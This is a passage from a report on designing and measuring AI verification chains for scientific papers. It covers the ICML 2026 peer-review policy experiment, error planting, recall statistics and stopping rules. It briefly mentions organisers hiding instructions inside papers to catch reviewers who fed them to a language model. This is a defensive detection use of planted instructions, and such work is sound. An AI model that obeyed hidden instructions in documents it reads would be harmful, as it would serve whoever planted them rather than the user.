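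People should review the most important items first, starting with unresolved claims that the conclusion depends on, then serious errors that the proposer and validator disagree about. They should also reserve some time to check a random sample of accepted claims.

People can do this work much faster with AI reports. Yue and colleagues had ten graduate students with reviewing experience assess 36 papers. The students found 5.6 known problems per paper in 96 minutes when working alone, compared with 9.4 in 25 minutes with a FactReview report. The advantage may be somewhat overstated, because annotators compiled the list of known problems from claims that FactReview's own software had proposed.

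### Is the human check independent?

A person who reads the AI's report first may adopt its mistakes. *Can AI Help Fix Peer Review Instead of Breaking It?* (Verma, 2026) reports that about one in seven of the AAAI reviewers and committee members who answered a survey said the AI review had changed their evaluation. A reviewer who receives no official AI report may still have consulted a model privately.

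The best evidence on private use comes from a randomised experiment at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026) compared two policies. One banned reviewers from using language models. The other allowed reviewers to use models to understand papers and polish text, but not to judge papers or draft reviews.

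The organisers randomly moved 1,686 of the 16,877 papers whose authors had agreed to the permissive policy to the ban, under which every reviewer had to work without AI. The conference accepted 27.0% of the papers under the ban and 26.5% of the others, with average scores of 3.31 and 3.32 respectively on a six-point scale. Reviews under the permissive policy were about 7% longer. Scores were also almost identical in a second comparison, of 940 papers that each had reviewers randomly assigned to both policies.

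Many reviewers broke the rules, so the comparison between the two policies does not show that AI has no effect on reviews. In an anonymous survey after the review process, 165 of 732 reviewers under the ban (22.5%) said they had used a language model. Under the permissive policy, 36.5% reported a use that the rules explicitly prohibited. Papers under the permissive policy could also have some reviewers who were subject to the ban, which made the two groups more alike.

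The policy changed behaviour somewhat. Detection software classified 48% of a sample of reviews by people randomly assigned to the ban as human-written, compared with 35% for those assigned to the permissive policy. Such software can mistake polished human text for AI text, and the survey was voluntary, so neither source gives an exact rate of AI use. The experiment shows that changing the policy hardly changed the decisions, but it didn't measure how many errors the reviewers found.

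The organisers had hidden instructions in the papers under the ban to catch reviewers who uploaded them to a model. This flagged only about 1.5% of the reviews, far below the share of reviewers who admitted using AI. The designers of a verification chain therefore can't assume that a human opinion is independent just because the rules require it. They could ask people to record a verdict and a reason before opening the AI findings, at least for the random sample. That would make copying less likely, though a reviewer could still consult a model in private. NeurIPS has designed an experiment that logs everything reviewers ask an AI assistant and hides from area chairs how much guidance the reviewers had. This should be more informative than a survey.

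### Measuring a chain

A team can measure a chain's recall by planting known errors and counting how many the chain catches. If it catches 30 of 50, recall is 60%, with a 95% interval of about 46% to 72%. If another chain catches 35, it could be better, or the difference could be due to chance.

The team should count the errors caught at each stage. If the proposer reports 36 of the 50 errors and the validator confirms 30 of them, the validator has rejected six true findings, which a better proposer would not recover.

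Several details can spoil the measurement:

- **The number of errors.** The checker shouldn't know how many errors to expect. In *Prompt Framing Distorts Count Based Evaluation of LLM Error Detection* (2026), telling GPT-5.4 the number raised its score for reporting the right count from 0.58 to 0.99. Its score for describing the right errors stayed at 0.20.
- **The reason for a rejection.** A checker can reject a faulty argument for a bad reason. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *FindTheFlaws*, therefore score separately whether a model recognises that a solution is wrong and whether it identifies the actual mistake. Only the latter should count as a catch.
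- **The AI judge that counts the catches.** In a test by Teo and colleagues, the judge recognised only 86.8% of the correct detections. If such a judge counts 30 catches, the true number is probably closer to 35.
- **The mix of errors.** *Auditing AI peer reviewers* used four types of error at three levels of severity, with only four errors in each copy of a paper. A single overall percentage would have hidden large differences between the types.

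Measuring false alarms requires papers without planted errors. Any real paper may still contain errors of its own, so people have to check every flag. If the chain wrongly flags 6 of 300 claims that people judge sound, the false-alarm rate is 2%, with an interval of about 1% to 4%.

Finally, people should recheck a random sample of the claims that the chain accepted. If they find no errors in 60 claims, the 95% upper bound on the error rate is about 5%, because at that rate fewer than one in twenty such samples would be free of errors. Showing that the rate is below 1% would take about 300 claims with no errors. The sample should cover many papers, because errors within one paper often have a common cause. People also miss errors, and if they notice only 80% of those in the sample, the upper bound from 60 claims rises to about 6%.

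A team can also estimate the number of remaining errors from the overlap between two checkers. Biologists use this method, called capture–recapture, to count animals. If the checkers find *n*₁ and *n*₂ errors, with *m* in common, the estimated total is

(*n*₁ + 1)(*n*₂ + 1) / (*m* + 1) − 1.

Suppose one checker finds 30 errors and another finds 24, with 18 in common. The estimated total is about 40, and the checkers found 36 different errors between them, so about four remain. But if each list also contains ten false findings of its own, the estimate rises to about 75. *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026) describes the same problem in ecology, where errors in genetic tests create "ghost" animals that nobody catches again. Checkers that share blind spots cause the opposite mistake, because their large overlap makes the estimate too low. The method is therefore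 safe only when the findings have been validated and the checkers are fairly independent, and random rechecks are easier to trust.

### When to stop

Some systems stop revising when the draft barely changes between rounds. *AstroReview* (2025), which reviews and improves telescope proposals, stops when a new draft is nearly identical to the last one and its score has risen by less than a point, or after three rounds. But a draft may stay the same because the author agent ignored a valid complaint.

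A better rule uses the measured yield of the next round. On a trial batch of papers, the team runs one more round and counts the new true findings, *T*, and the new false findings, *F*, that get past the validator. As before, *r* is the chance that the author agent repairs a real error, and *h* the chance that a false alarm spoils a sound claim. By the break-even condition, another round improves the paper only if

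*r* · *T* > *h* · *F*,

and it is worth running only if the difference justifies the cost.

The second round with questions and answers in Song's experiment fails this test. With *r* at 0.75 and *h* at 0.25, it would repair about 0.28 errors per artifact and create 0.81. If a validator kept 90% of the true findings and 10% of the false ones, the round would repair 0.25 errors per artifact and create 0.08, a net reduction of about one error for every six artifacts. Whether to run the round would then depend on its cost.

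*SEPAL* (2026) shows the same diminishing returns when models revise their answers after criticism. The first round corrected 6.5% of the answers and turned 3.2% from right to wrong. By the fourth round, the totals had risen only to 7.8% and 4.1%, so three further rounds improved accuracy by 0.4 percentage points.

The team should set the stopping rule before the first round, or it may stop when the results happen to look good. *Seen Is Set in Stone* (2026) describes a study in which new AI readers checked a set of test scenarios in repeated rounds. It discloses that the researchers set the stopping threshold after round one and revised it after rounds four, five and six, each time knowing the results so far. No new reader checked the fixes they made after round seven.

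### Cost, lost findings and unnatural errors

The model calls are cheap. FactReview spends $3.20 per paper on them, and an average of $14.40 in total when it completes an experiment. Code is a bigger obstacle. Of 28 papers with code, only 8 produced a run that could settle at least one claim. Human time is also expensive, so a full chain makes little sense for a paper that nobody will build on.

Strict standards also leave some true claims unapproved. At its normal setting, FactReview labelled 77.6% of the supported claims as supported. A more lenient setting raised this to 84.7%, but it also raised the share of problematic claims that were approved from 6.8% to 10.4%. A chain that deleted every claim it couldn't confirm would lose much of a good paper. Unresolved claims should therefore stay in the paper with a visible label, unless the conclusion depends on them.

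Planted errors are a more serious weakness because their difficulty depends on whoever plants them. The models found nearly every error in Litvak's first set, so Litvak had to make the errors subtler. A recall of 60% can therefore mean a mediocre chain or hard errors. Random rechecks avoid this problem because they look for the errors that papers actually contain. A team needs both, since the rechecks show how many errors remain but not how many the chain removed.

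### The case for less structure

Strong models may not need as many stages. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, GPT-5.5 with a single long prompt found 81.1% of the planted errors in machine-learning papers. Skepthical, a system with specialist agents for citations, mathematics and numbers, found 76.7%, and the difference could be due to chance. On astrophysics papers, Skepthical found 70.6% and GPT-5.5 found 61.3%, but GPT-5.5 found 68.9% with a shorter prompt.

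Structure helped when it forced a model to look at evidence. Claude Code could download cited papers but never did, and it found 26.7% of the citation errors in astrophysics. Skepthical had to read the cited papers and found 46.7%. In machine learning, Skepthical's advantage disappeared, probably because the models had already learned the literature. Yue and colleagues gave OpenAI's Codex the same model, instructions and budget as FactReview but let it organise its own work. Codex approved 15.3% of the problematic claims, more than twice FactReview's 6.8%.

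Using different models may also help more than adding stages. In Litvak's test, the best system caught 71 errors, while all the general-purpose models together caught 91. Running the same model again found nothing new. But Litvak didn't measure false alarms, and combining reviewers' findings also combines their false alarms.

These results favour giving a strong model freedom in how it reads the paper and looks for errors, while keeping strict rules for evidence, status and revisions. The evidence behind those rules varies:

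| Design rule | What it rests on |
|---|---|
| Make the checker open the source | Experiment; the benefit depends on the field |
| Let fixed rules set the final status | Experiment by FactReview's developers |
| Separate proposing errors from validating them | Experiments on mathematical proofs |
| Revise only confirmed errors | Experiments on code; reasoning for papers |
| Propose errors in a fresh context | Weak and partly withdrawn experimental results |
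| Keep the record outside the author agent | Mainly reasoning, with one small test of a whole system |
| Check for missing statements | Reasoning from errors that every system missed |
| Reopen only the claims a revision affects | Reasoning |
| Record the human verdict before showing the AI's | Reasoning |

No study has tested all six stages together. A team that builds such a chain can test each stage by rerunning the chain without it on the same papers. Yue and colleagues did this with FactReview's checks and found that the literature search mattered most. Without it, the share of problematic claims that the system found fell by 14.6 percentage points. If removing a stage changes neither recall nor false alarms, the team can drop that stage and spend the money on human checks.
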